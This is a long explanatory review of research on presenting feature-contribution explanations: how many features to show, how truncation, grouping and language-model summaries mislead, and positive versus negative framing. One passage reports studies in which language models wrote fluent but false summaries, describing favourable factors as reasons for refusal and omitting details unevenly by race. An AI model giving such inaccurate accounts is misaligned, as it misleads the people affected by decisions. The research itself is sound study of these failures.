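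People did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart. The researchers' regression estimates that a typical participant would answer about 87% of the basic questions correctly with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. The waterfall plot was no better than the bar chart overall. For questions about combining contributions, the estimates were 56% for the waterfall plot and 49% for the bar chart, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had already practised with another chart did slightly better with the waterfall plot on some questions.

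The researchers suggest that the extra effort of reading a waterfall plot may cancel out the benefit of its extra information, but they did not measure effort. They redesigned the two elaborate charts, for instance by making the waterfall plot run from top to bottom, and tested them with another 279 people, but the changes made little difference. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts.

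All of the charts in this study had 12 features, so the results can show the effect of extra visual information but not of more features. People struggled with signed quantities even in a plain bar chart. They got fewer than half of the questions about direction right, although this was partly because of trick questions about what would happen if a feature changed.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with 236 people, who estimated house prices with help from a model. Some got no explanation, some got importance scores for the features, and others got counterfactuals, which describe how the house would have to differ for the model to predict another price. The counterfactuals gave either a single value for a feature or a range of values.

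People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than people with no explanation, and chose to rely on the model more often. Relying on it was usually wise, since their own estimates tended to be worse. Importance scores and single-value counterfactuals brought no significant improvement. A range contains more information than a single value, so here the richer explanation seems to have helped. But the paper's claim that ranges were clearly superior to the other explanations is too strong, because the differences between the three kinds were not statistically significant. No kind of explanation made people significantly better at guessing what the model would predict for a new house.

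The experiment also included cases where people saw only seven of the ten facts about a house. In these cases, people in every group let the model decide more than half of the time, and seeing ranges no longer made a difference. Hiding facts differs from shortening an explanation because it removes information people could use for their own estimate.

Specialists may want much more information. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) showed machine-learning experts a model that predicts kidney injury, first with one explanation and then with others that complemented it. The experts' performance and confidence improved as they saw more explanations. Some of the improvement could have come from extra time with the case, but the experts were evidently able to handle several charts.

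### Is there a right number of features?

These experiments do not support a fixed limit on the number of features. To set a rule for displays, researchers would need to show different people two, five, ten or twenty contributions from the same model, and none of these experiments included that comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared models with two and eight features, so they couldn't have found a threshold in between. Lage and colleagues varied the length of rules, not the number of features, and fitted a straight line to the response times from three lengths. The ten features in the revised child welfare table and the five in the models for phone customers and smokers were reasonable design choices, but nobody derived either number from evidence about readers.

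The case for adjusting the number of features to the task is much stronger. Seeing two weights helped people work out what a model would predict but did not improve their price estimates. Single weights were quick to read but poorly suited to what-if questions. People understood the music recommender best when they got the fullest explanation, though they were not making an important decision at the same time.

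People can also often compensate for a longer explanation by reading it more slowly, but a screener with a minute or two to discuss a case or a doctor between patients doesn't have time to do this. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since the experiments measured how long people took but rarely limited their time.

The effect of expertise is less clear. Collaris and colleagues expected people with better visual skills or more knowledge of AI to benefit from complex charts, but found no evidence that they did. However, participants rated their own skills, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. None of these studies compared experienced loan officers or social workers with beginners using lists of different lengths. People who know a field well can probably handle a longer list by grouping its features into larger units, as people do when they read the letters CIAFBI as CIA and FBI.

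The right length for an explanation can vary even between two people rejected for the same loan. Someone who only wants to know the main reason may need a single line, while someone who suspects that the bank used a wrong figure has to see every feature.

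## How can an explanation be shortened without misleading people?

An applicant may want only the main reasons for a refusal, but the explanation still shouldn't misrepresent the rest. Software can show only the largest contributions, drop those below a certain size, merge related features, put the details behind a button, or have a language model write a summary. Each method hides different information, and readers often don't notice what is missing.

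### Three contributions out of ten

Suppose that a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, and that the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. The average prediction is 0.30, but for this applicant the model predicts 0.62. Ten features account for the difference of 0.32 (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Existing debt | +0.15 |
| Missed payments | +0.10 |
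| Income | −0.08 |
| Length of the loan | +0.07 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.05 |
| Postcode | +0.04 |
| Time in current job | −0.04 |
| Number of credit cards | +0.03 |
| Age of bank account | +0.02 |
| Savings | −0.02 |

The three largest contributions add up to +0.17, just over half of the change. A reader who sees only these and adds them to the baseline gets 0.47, which is below the bank's limit, so the explanation seems to support approving a loan that the bank refused. Few applicants will do this sum, but the others may still believe that they have seen every reason for the refusal.

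One extra row restores the total:

| Feature | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0.30 |
| Existing debt | +0.15 | 0.45 |
| Missed payments | +0.10 | 0.55 |
| Income | −0.08 | 0.47 |
| All other features (7) | +0.15 | 0.62 |

The applicant can now see that seven features with smaller effects together mattered as much as the debt, and that they took the prediction over the limit. But the row shows only their net effect. Five of the seven features raised the risk by 0.21 in total, and two lowered it by 0.06. If the increases and decreases had cancelled out, the row would have shown 0.00, as if none of the seven mattered. Using separate rows for the features that raised the risk and those that lowered it would solve this and add only one line.

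### A fixed number or a minimum size

A chart that always shows three features may include nearly all of the explanation for one applicant but half of it for another. Showing every feature whose contribution reaches a minimum size adapts better to each case. With a minimum of 0.05, the chart above would show five features, which add up to +0.29, and the rest would add up to only +0.03.

Thresholds fail when many small effects build up. If ten features each contributed +0.04, the prediction would be 0.70 and the chart would be empty. A developer can avoid this by adding features until they cover a chosen share of the contributions' total size, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the original example, the sizes add up to 0.60. The top three features cover 55% of that total, and it takes six to cover at least 80%.

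Readers could also set the threshold for hiding features themselves, as a few participants suggested in *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI, using cards that showed different kinds of explanation for four situations, such as selling a house or checking one's risk of diabetes. One participant thought that hiding features below a threshold would reduce cognitive load. But a reader who has never seen the hidden features has little basis for choosing the threshold.

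Another suggestion was to show only the order of the features and reveal the exact scores on demand. The loan applicant would see a list beginning "existing debt, missed payments, income". Nothing in the list would show that income counted in the applicant's favour, and many applicants would probably assume it counted against them. An arrow beside each feature could show whether it helped or hurt the application, without the numbers.

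People also use such rankings to decide what to do. One participant saw that body weight mattered more than exercise for predicted diabetes risk, and planned to eat differently instead of going to the gym every day. The ranking didn't support this plan, because it didn't show how much each change would alter the prediction or affect the person's health. A short list may make this mistake more likely by leaving fewer features to choose from. Jin and colleagues recommend a warning that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world. The researchers used the interviews to gather design ideas and did not test whether people understood the shortened versions better.

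### What people read into an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

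One explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. When the chart contained the answer, 68% of participants got it right. They did much worse with statements they couldn't check against the chart, such as that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The bars had no plus or minus signs, so they didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. Participants who thought the chart showed this were more confident than those who recognised that it didn't.

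People were best at recognising missing information in counterfactuals, but only 39% correctly answered that they could not infer the statement, barely more than if they had guessed among the three options. Participants who were good at reading the information in the explanations were no better at noticing what was missing.

Another explanation showed how the prediction would vary with the values of two features. The researchers had picked these two at random from those the model used, but participants tended to think they were the most important. A bank might choose which reasons to show on some other basis, such as whether the applicant can change them. This result suggests that many applicants would still take them for the main reasons.

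The problem may be smaller than the study suggests, because people often assume that a survey question has a definite answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was correct four times. Xuan and colleagues also didn't test a shortened list of contributions to a single prediction. Still, a label can state how the features were chosen in a few words, such as "The 3 largest of 10 reasons" or "Reasons you may be able to change", which mean different things to an applicant. Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest stating an explanation's limits outright, though they did not test whether this helps.

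### Merging related features

Merging shortens the list without dropping anything from the total. The ten loan features might become five:

| Group | Features | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and credit | Existing debt, recent credit applications, number of credit cards | +0.23 |
| Banking record | Missed payments, age of bank account | +0.12 |
| Income and security | Income, time in current job, savings | −0.14 |
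| This loan | Length of the loan | +0.07 |
| Area | Postcode | +0.04 |

The group values add up to the full +0.32, but they leave out the detail within each group, which matters to an applicant who wants to check a particular figure. If the bank has recorded a credit application that the applicant never made, the applicant can't tell from "Debt and credit, +0.23".

Grouping features can also hide opposite effects. If the bank grouped postcode and time in current job as "Personal circumstances", their contributions of +0.04 and −0.04 would add up to 0.00 on the chart, and the applicant would conclude that neither had any effect. Groups are safer when their features push in the same direction, but the directions vary from person to person and the groups are usually fixed. The software could split a group whenever a large contribution inside it cancels another.

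When a feature is spread over many columns, like occupation in the census data, those columns should be merged before any cut. Otherwise, the feature can be lost as its columns are cut one by one.

### Details on request

A button that opens the full list avoids the problem only for people who press it. One participant in the EUCA interviews suggested letting users click on a feature for more detail, but added, "I don't think everyone is going to click it".

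Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, compared showing extra information on the page with putting extra information behind buttons. They asked 80 people with little knowledge of AI or insurance to help a fictional customer understand the price of her car insurance. All participants saw a card for each feature with its SHAP contribution in euros.

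Some participants also got an introduction to how the system set prices, an insurance expert's note on why each feature mattered, and a card explaining that gender did not affect the price. Others could sort the cards, for instance to put features the customer could change first, and open pages that showed the price for other values, such as a different car.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, 1 to 6 |
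|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Both additions made people significantly more satisfied, but exploration did not improve their understanding. Context seemed to help, though the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The questions covered which features affected the price, in which direction, and whether the effects would be the same for someone else. They did not cover what another car would cost, the kind of information the extra pages showed. In the admissions study described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that interaction did improve understanding, so the benefit probably depends on what people can explore and what they need to know.

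The researchers also excluded nine of their 91 recruits because screen recordings showed that they had answered without interacting with the interface. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a bank can't exclude applicants who never press the button, so it has to put whatever they need to know on the first screen.

The gender card is an exception to the idea that a good explanation contains only what mattered. It is included to tell customers that the model did not use gender, since they might otherwise suspect that it did. A similar note could have helped the child welfare screeners who wrongly assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score.

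An explanation could also start simple and give more detail later, as Springer and Whittaker suggest in *Progressive Disclosure* (2019). They studied a program that judged the mood of a piece of writing. People expected a version that gave feedback step by step to work better, but changed their minds after using it, apparently because the constant feedback distracted them and disrupted their simple ideas of how the program worked. However, part of the benefit of showing less came from hiding possible errors. That may be harmless in a program that rates moods, but a loan applicant may need to see the errors first.

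### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can turn a list of contributions into a few sentences of ordinary prose. Developers usually give it contributions that another method, such as SHAP, has already computed, so that it doesn't have to guess the reasons for the prediction.

In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize the three largest contributions to predictions about house prices and students' results. The researchers rated the summaries themselves. On a scale where 2 meant no errors, GPT-4 averaged 1.79 for correctness and GPT-3.5 1.21. They thought high-stakes decisions would require a consistent 2.

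In a small pilot study, 12 of 20 participants preferred the summaries to bar charts, and four preferred the charts. Participants also rated the summaries higher for being "sufficiently detailed" (4.17 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for the charts), although both formats started from the same three contributions. So prose can seem more complete than a chart even when it leaves out just as many features.

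There is some evidence that summaries also improve comprehension. In *Tell Me a Story!*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) found that people correctly answered significantly more questions about a credit decision when given a written account than when given SHAP values alone. Over 90% of a general audience also found the accounts convincing, but a convincing account can mislead people if it is false.

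Shorter summaries may be less accurate. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write summaries and then grade them from 0 to 4 on several measures. When GPT-4o had no examples to imitate, its summaries scored 4.00 for both accuracy and completeness but only 0.85 for conciseness. One handwritten example raised conciseness to 3.75, while accuracy fell to 3.29 and completeness to 3.51.

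Some of this decline may come from grading errors. The grader seems to have marked phrases such as "the larger file size" as wrong because it lacked information about what size was normal. It is also unclear why the paper gives its two best settings an accuracy of 3.80 when its scores for the nine datasets in those settings average about 3.2.

Explingo passes only the largest contributions to the language model, and a summary gets full marks for completeness if it covers all of them. For the loan applicant, a summary of the top three features could therefore score perfectly while accounting for only 0.17 of a 0.32 change.

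### Plausible mistakes

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports a larger test. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, again from the three largest SHAP contributions. The table shows how often the models got a feature's direction and rank right, and what share of the three features they mentioned.

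| Language model | Direction correct | Order correct | Features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |

The models rarely left out a feature, but the smaller ones often got wrong whether it helped or hurt the person. In 86% of these errors, the summary presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in one dataset, but GPT-4o mini presented it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. It gave the sensible-sounding reason that more experience goes with stability and commitment, so a reader would have no cause to doubt the explanation. Women in the dataset were more likely to have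 one to five years of experience, so they got more of the wrong explanations.

Cutting the list to three features may have caused some of the errors. In a third of the student cases, all three contributions favoured the student, yet the decision was to assign remedial classes. The reason must have been outside those three features, perhaps in the smaller contributions or in the rule that a 10% risk of failing was enough. Two of the models produced a false reason by describing strengths as weaknesses, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". Adding a line for all other features might have let the models write something true, though the researchers didn't test this.

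Word limits can also affect who gets a full explanation. When Van den Bulck and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the race of law school applicants, it added a note to 38% of non-white applicants' summaries and 12% of white applicants' summaries saying that race and gender had played no role. The summaries were limited to 250 words, and those with the note mentioned fewer of the features outside the top three. Non-white applicants' summaries covered 14.7% of these features when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it wasn't.

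Software can catch many mistakes before anyone reads the summary. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used a language model to extract each feature's value, direction and rank from a finished summary. A simple program then compared them with the SHAP table and sent any errors back for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of this cut the number of unfaithful summaries by 90%. The summaries covered only the four largest contributions, and checking those for errors can't show whether four are enough.

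### Why a convincing summary can be a problem

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how written explanations affect decisions. In the study, 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

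People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, whether the model was right or wrong, but their decisions were no more accurate. The explanations were GPT-4o's reasons for its own predictions, not summaries of SHAP values, so the result may not fully apply to such summaries. Still, it suggests that readers can't easily tell whether a fluent explanation is a good one.

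*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when it explained them. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A summary should therefore be no longer than its content requires, and it should leave out general remarks about why debt is risky.

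### Who decides what to leave out?

In most of these systems a developer sets the number of features, and the person affected never learns that there was a choice. A language model may then leave out more information without being asked to. In the law school summaries, for instance, the models mentioned an applicant's undergraduate grades in 45% of cases if the grades were above the average for accepted applicants, but in only 25% if they were below it.

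The organisation that makes the decision also has an interest in which reasons people see. A bank can easily defend using debt and missed payments, but postcode is harder to defend because it can stand in for ethnicity. In the example, postcode falls outside the top three. The applicant may still have a right to know that the bank used it, however small its contribution. Van den Bulck and colleagues quote Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could argue that postcode, with a contribution of +0.04, is not a main element.

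The size of a feature's contribution is a poor test of whether an explanation can leave it out, because the same contribution can change the decision for one applicant and not for another. Removing the postcode's contribution of +0.04 would lower one applicant's prediction from 0.62 to 0.58, still a refusal, but would lower another's from 0.52 to 0.48, which is below the limit for refusal.

One solution is to always list certain features, even if their contributions are small. These could include features that could stand in for ethnicity or sex, features with estimated values, and features that contributed enough to change the decision. They should appear with their contributions under a separate heading, because readers may otherwise assume that every listed feature was a main reason for the decision.

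A complete list can also hide a troubling feature, since few people would find it on line 300 of the child welfare table. But a lawyer or a regulator could search that table, while they can't search features that the bank never disclosed. The full list is especially important for finding patterns across many people. If a postcode adds 0.04 to the predicted risk of everyone in a district, it may never appear among anyone's top three reasons. The residents could then compare all their refusal letters and still not discover that their address had counted against them.

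## What is positive framing, and does it make explanations easier to understand?

Positive framing states every contribution in terms of the outcome the reader wants, so a plus sign means good news and a minus sign means bad news. Without it, an applicant who gets the full list of reasons still has to work out which of them helped, because a plus sign marks a reason for refusal if the model predicts rejection.

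"Positive" can also describe the wording of a fact, as when the child welfare tool replaced "False" values with statements that were true of the case, or an explanation that gives only the favourable reasons. Positive framing still includes unfavourable reasons, so the applicant's debt stays on the chart with a minus sign.

The wording of a fact and the framing of its contribution are separate choices. Suppose that a clean payment record improves an applicant's chance of approval by six points. (The numbers in this section's loan examples are invented.)

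| How the chart states the fact | Effect on the chance of rejection | Effect on the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| "Missed a payment: False" | −6 | +6 |
| "Paid every bill on time" | −6 | +6 |

A reader who sees "Missed a payment: False" and −6 has to reverse both the fact and the number. Avoiding both steps requires rewording the fact and switching the number to the chance of approval, which gives "Paid every bill on time, +6".

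### One loan in two frames

Suppose that a model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of approval. One applicant's debt lowers this by 20 points and their income raises it by 8, so the model predicts 38%. The bank could also show the same prediction as a chance of rejection:

| | Chance of approval | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% |
| Debt | −20 | +20 |
| Income | +8 | −8 |
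| Prediction | 38% | 62% |

If *p* is the predicted chance of approval, *b* the baseline and *φᵢ* the contribution of feature *i*, then

$$p = b + \sum_i \phi_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-p = (1-b) + \sum_i (-\phi_i).$$

The Shapley values for rejection are the Shapley values for approval with their signs reversed. A developer can therefore switch frames without retraining the model or running SHAP again, and both frames describe the model equally faithfully. The baseline also has to change from the probability of approval to the probability of rejection, although both are 50% here.

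Many SHAP charts use log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of approval are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of approval and the chance of rejection, about −0.49 for this applicant. The log-odds of rejection are +0.49, and each feature's contribution also changes sign.

Reversing the signs is less helpful when there are more than two outcomes. A bank's model might approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff. If an applicant's debt lowers the chance of approval by 20 points, it might raise the chance of refusal by 12 and the chance of referral by 8. Reversing the sign gives +20 for the chance of not getting immediate approval, which combines refusals with cases that are still open.

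### The extra step

To understand "Debt +20" on the rejection chart, the applicant has to notice that the debt raised the prediction, remember that the prediction is a chance of rejection, and conclude that the debt hurt the application. People may skip the middle step and read plus as good and minus as bad. That reading is right for every feature on the approval chart but wrong for every feature on the rejection chart, where the applicant would see the debt as a strength and the income as the problem.

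Colours can still cause people to misread the chart. SHAP's standard charts use red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. Collaris and colleagues say this is the opposite of common colour schemes and may cause mistakes. On the approval chart, the applicant's income would be red and the debt blue. Someone who associates red with danger would again misread both, even though the signs now match what the applicant wants.

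Positive framing also requires the developer to know which outcome the reader wants. This is easy to know for a loan applicant but harder for someone using a house-price model, because sellers want a high price and buyers want a low one. The software could reverse the signs for buyers and show savings, but an estate agent who works with both would then have to remember which version was on the screen.

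### Putting the meaning beside the number

A semantic label states what the direction of a contribution means, so the reader doesn't have to remember what the model predicts. Hadash and colleagues give the example "this feature leads to +5% eligibility". In the loan example, labels could look like this:

| Frame | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, no label | +20 | −8 |
| Rejection, with label | +20 points chance of rejection | −8 points chance of rejection |
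| Approval, no label | −20 | +8 |
| Approval, with label | −20 points chance of approval | +8 points chance of approval |

The label makes it hard to mistake "+20 points chance of rejection" for good news. With "−8 points chance of rejection", the reader still has to work out that less of a bad thing is good, which is a little awkward. The approval label also removes this step.

Labels are also useful when readers want different outcomes. "Raises the price by €20,000" is equally clear to the buyer and the seller, so both can use the same chart. The terms "risk factor" and "protective factor" served the same purpose for the child welfare screeners, though "protective" was too strong a word.

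The example from Hadash and colleagues has a similar problem. "Leads to" suggests that the feature causes eligibility, and the percentage is ambiguous. If the baseline is 50%, "+5%" could mean a rise to 55% or by a twentieth, to 52.5%. A more careful label would be "5 points above the average applicant's predicted chance of approval, because of income". Repeating this on every line would make the chart much longer, so a developer might put most of it in a column heading.

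Some readers may not need the extra words. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, charts with general text, and charts with text that a language model had tailored to the context. Participants rated how understandable each version was on five questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Laypeople rated charts with general text higher than charts alone, and charts with tailored text highest. Doctors rated all three versions consistently high and said they cared more about concise, focused text than about elaboration. The study supports adding text for laypeople, but it didn't test whether the text should refer to approval or rejection.

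### The study behind the rule

In a study presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2022, Hadash and colleagues asked participants to judge how understandable explanations were for loan applications and music recommendations, using different combinations of framing and labelling. Positive framing made the explanations more understandable, even when the prediction was negative.

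That last result matters because a developer might reasonably explain whichever outcome the model predicts, since a refused applicant wants to know why the bank said no. Positive framing keeps the meaning of the signs the same for refused and approved applicants, but explaining the predicted outcome does not. For example, if a bank approves anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, and two applicants have chances of 49% and 51%, the same debt could appear as +20 on the first applicant's chart, which explains rejection, and −20 on the second's, which explains approval. If the first applicant earned a little more and was approved on applying again, every sign on the chart would flip.

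The study also found that semantic labels eliminated the effect of framing on understandability, but that positive labels did better than negative ones. These results seem to conflict. Perhaps the direction of the numbers or bars no longer mattered once labels were present, but it did matter whether the label referred to a good or bad outcome. "+8 points chance of approval" would then be easier to understand than "−8 points chance of rejection".

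The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not the number of participants, the rating scale or the size of any difference. It also combines the results for loans and music, although a refused loan can upset someone's plans and a bad song only wastes a few minutes. If positive framing helped equally in both tasks, the benefit probably came from easier reading. If it helped mainly with loans, people may have found it more pleasant to read about approval than rejection.

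The study relied on participants' own ratings of understandability, which can miss the mistake that positive framing is meant to prevent. Someone who misreads "Debt +20" on a rejection chart as good news may still find the chart clear and rate it highly, so the ratings could understate the benefit of positive framing. They could also overstate it if people rated the friendlier wording higher but understood both versions equally well.

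A fairly simple comprehension test could settle this. Researchers could show each participant one of the four versions in the label table, ask whether the debt helped or hurt the application, and record errors and response times. If Hadash and colleagues are right, people should make the most mistakes with the unlabelled rejection chart, and labels should remove most of the difference between the frames.

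Nobody seems to have published such a test or a replication of the original framing study. The closest is the house-price study by Collaris and colleagues, including Martijn Willemsen, who also worked on the framing study. They cite the framing study as a reason to choose carefully which side of a chart counts as positive, but all of their charts explained the predicted price, so they did not compare frames. Their participants struggled with questions about direction, but the study doesn't show how much of that difficulty came from the frame.

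### From a chart to an argument

Hadash and colleagues built their suggestions into ArgueView, a free Python package that turns feature contributions into text. A developer trains a model, computes the contributions with a method such as LIME or SHAP, and passes both to ArgueView. Its example programs explain credit decisions with LIME and with SHAP.

ArgueView organises its text using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, whose parts include a claim, the facts behind it, the general rule that connects the facts to the claim, and possible exceptions. In the loan example, the claim could be that the bank should refuse the loan, and the applicant's debt would be the main fact supporting it. The rule would be that the model gives people with more debt a lower chance of approval. The applicant's income would count against the claim.

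This structure gives each feature a role that a plain list of numbers doesn't show. It also complicates the framing, because the claim is that the bank should refuse, and a fact that supports refusal is bad news for the applicant. If the text calls the debt a "supporting" reason, the reader has to work out what it supports. Wording such as "your debt lowered your chance of approval" avoids the problem whichever claim the text starts from. ArgueView's project page explains how to install and run the software but reports no tests of its text with readers.

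### Why negation slows people down

Psychologists already had reasons to expect positive framing to make explanations easier to understand. In an experiment published in 1959, Peter Wason found that people completed affirmative sentences about simple arrangements of coloured squares faster than negative ones.

In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase proposed a step-by-step explanation for the extra time. Their participants judged whether a sentence was true of a picture showing a star and a plus sign, one above the other. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running experiments, offers a 128-trial version of the task in which people press one key for true and another for false.

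According to Clark and Chase, people start by assuming that the sentence is true. They then compare its parts with the picture and switch their answer at every mismatch. Each switch takes time, and a negative sentence also takes longer to absorb in the first place. If the picture shows a star above a plus, the account works like this:

| Sentence | Mismatches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | None | True |
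| The plus is above the star | Order | False |
| The star isn't above the plus | Negation | False |
| The plus isn't above the star | Order and negation | True |

The account predicts that people answer the first sentence fastest and the last one slowest. For the last sentence, the wrong order changes the answer from true to false, and the negation changes it back.

An honest explanation contains only true statements, so any negative fact in it, such as "Child does not have siblings", is a true negative, the slowest of these types. The comparison isn't exact, because readers usually accept the facts in an explanation without checking them against a picture. But someone who knows the case, such as a screener or the applicant, may well check each fact against what they know.

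One of the phone-company explanations by Rossberg and colleagues shows how confusing negative framing can get. It lists reasons why a customer will probably stay, then says that the customer's "techsupport category is not No" detracted from that prediction. The customer's value for technical support is almost certainly "No internet service", because the explanation gives that value for streaming, and technical support in this dataset is a service for internet customers. But a reader would naturally cancel the two negatives and conclude that the customer has technical support. Software that automatically turned "not No" into "Yes" would produce a clear but false sentence.

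A negative description can have several positive alternatives. For example, "not married" could mean single, divorced or widowed. Stating the fact positively therefore requires the original value, which the software can usually find in the data and print.

### Hidden negatives

Clark and Chase also found that people processed "above" faster than "below", as though they understood "below" partly as "not above". If "lowered" and "rejection" work in a similar way, as "not raised" and "not approved", some loan explanations contain more hidden negatives than others:

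| Explanation | Hidden negatives |
|---|---|
| Income raised the chance of approval | 0 |
| Debt lowered the chance of approval | 1 |
| Debt raised the chance of rejection | 1 |
| Income lowered the chance of rejection | 2 |

By this count, positive framing removes two hidden negatives from every favourable reason and none from the unfavourable ones. It should therefore help most with explanations that have many favourable reasons, and least with refusals based almost entirely on unfavourable ones. But Hadash and colleagues found a benefit even for negative predictions. Perhaps those explanations had enough favourable reasons to make a difference, or perhaps the shortcut of reading plus as good and minus as bad matters more than the number of negatives. Counting hidden negatives this way goes well beyond what Clark and Chase tested.

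### Do increases look bigger than decreases?

Positive framing also changes which contributions appear as increases, and people may judge increases differently from decreases. In October 2025, Courtney Lee, Christopher Bechler and Zakary Tormala reported in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* that people perceived research findings as larger, more important, and more deserving of funding and publication when the findings described an increase.

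*What Goes Up* (Walsh, 2026), an account from Stanford's business school, describes an invented finding used in the experiments. Some participants read that people are more likely to donate to charity after playing the word game Wordle, and others read that they are less likely to. Because these findings are opposites, a difference in reactions could come from the effects themselves rather than the wording. But according to Tormala, the pattern held when the researchers controlled for the exact effect. It also held across several fields of science and for participants with a PhD.

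The researchers explain the result by how easily people can picture a change. If someone adds two paper cups to a stack of three, you can see the new cups, but if someone removes two from a stack of five, you can't see the ones that were removed. In the experiments, participants found increases clearer than decreases, and this difference in clarity accounted for the difference in perceived size.

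The effect appeared in donations as well as ratings. In one experiment, people could give part of a possible $20 bonus to a charity that had identified how candidates' behaviour in job interviews affects their chances of being hired. Those who had read about behaviour that increases those chances gave more than those who had read about behaviour that decreases them. The researchers also examined nearly 74,000 journal articles and found that most described their results as increases, and that other scientists cited those articles more often. This doesn't establish that the wording led to more citations, because the articles differed in many other ways.

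Research on shopping suggests something similar. Washington State University's *Positive framing steers shoppers to premium products* reports that people in one study saw a stronger link between a product's price and its qualities when the description emphasised more of something good rather than less of something bad.

Both sets of results support the idea that some wordings are easier to understand, but they also show that an easier wording can change how large an effect seems. The rejection chart shows the debt as an increase of 20 points and the income as a decrease of 8, while the approval chart reverses the two directions. If people see increases as larger, the applicant might find the approval chart easier to read but underestimate how much the debt mattered compared with the income.

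The figures on the chart might prevent this. Most of the experiments by Lee, Bechler and Tormala described only the direction of an effect, while a loan chart shows the size of each contribution with a number and a bar drawn to scale. Walsh reports that Tormala accepts that this is possible but doubts it, since earlier research found that even a fixed difference between two numbers can look larger or smaller in a different context. A semantic label without a number, such as "your debt lowered your chance of approval", would give the applicant no figures that could prevent it.

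## Can positive framing distort judgement?

Developers use positive framing to make the signs on a chart easier to read, but naming the good outcome can also make people judge a case more favourably. This could affect a loan decision if the loan officer reads the chart before deciding, but not if the bank has already refused the applicant.

### 75% lean or 25% fat

People rate the same thing differently depending on whether its description names its good side or its bad side, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In the classic test, *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They preferred the beef labelled "75% lean", although both labels describe the same meat. *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences* (Levin and Lauriola) describes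 another of Levin's studies, in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef.

Levin, Schnittjer and Thee (1988), in *Information framing effects in social and personal decisions*, told some people that a new medical treatment had a 50% success rate and others that it had a 50% failure rate. Those who read about success rated the treatment as more effective and were more willing to recommend it, even to their own families. Both groups saw the same number, so the effect of framing can't be due only to 75 sounding better than 25.

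Positive framing may distort judgement through the associations that words carry. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that "percent lean" brought more favourable things to mind than "percent fat", and suggested that these associations affect people's judgement.

People may also treat the choice of words as a hint. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* explains that two descriptions can be true in the same circumstances and still give a listener different information. If speakers tend to mention whichever part is large or growing, someone who hears about a course's success rate can reasonably guess that most students pass. A bank's software that reports the chance of approval to every applicant gives no such hint, but readers don't know that and may assume approval is likely.

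The label on the beef had less effect once people tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain that people average the label with their own experience. If one label suggests a score of 8 out of 10, the other suggests 4, and the taste suggests 6, people who give label and taste equal weight end up at 7 or 5, so the gap is half as large. For the same reason, a loan officer who reads the applicant's whole file might be less affected by framing.

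However, extra information may not protect everyone from framing effects. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, had people taste chocolate from a realistic package labelled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The wording affected only the women, who cared more about the fat content. Framing might therefore have the most influence on readers who care most about the outcome.

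### Leaving out the bad news

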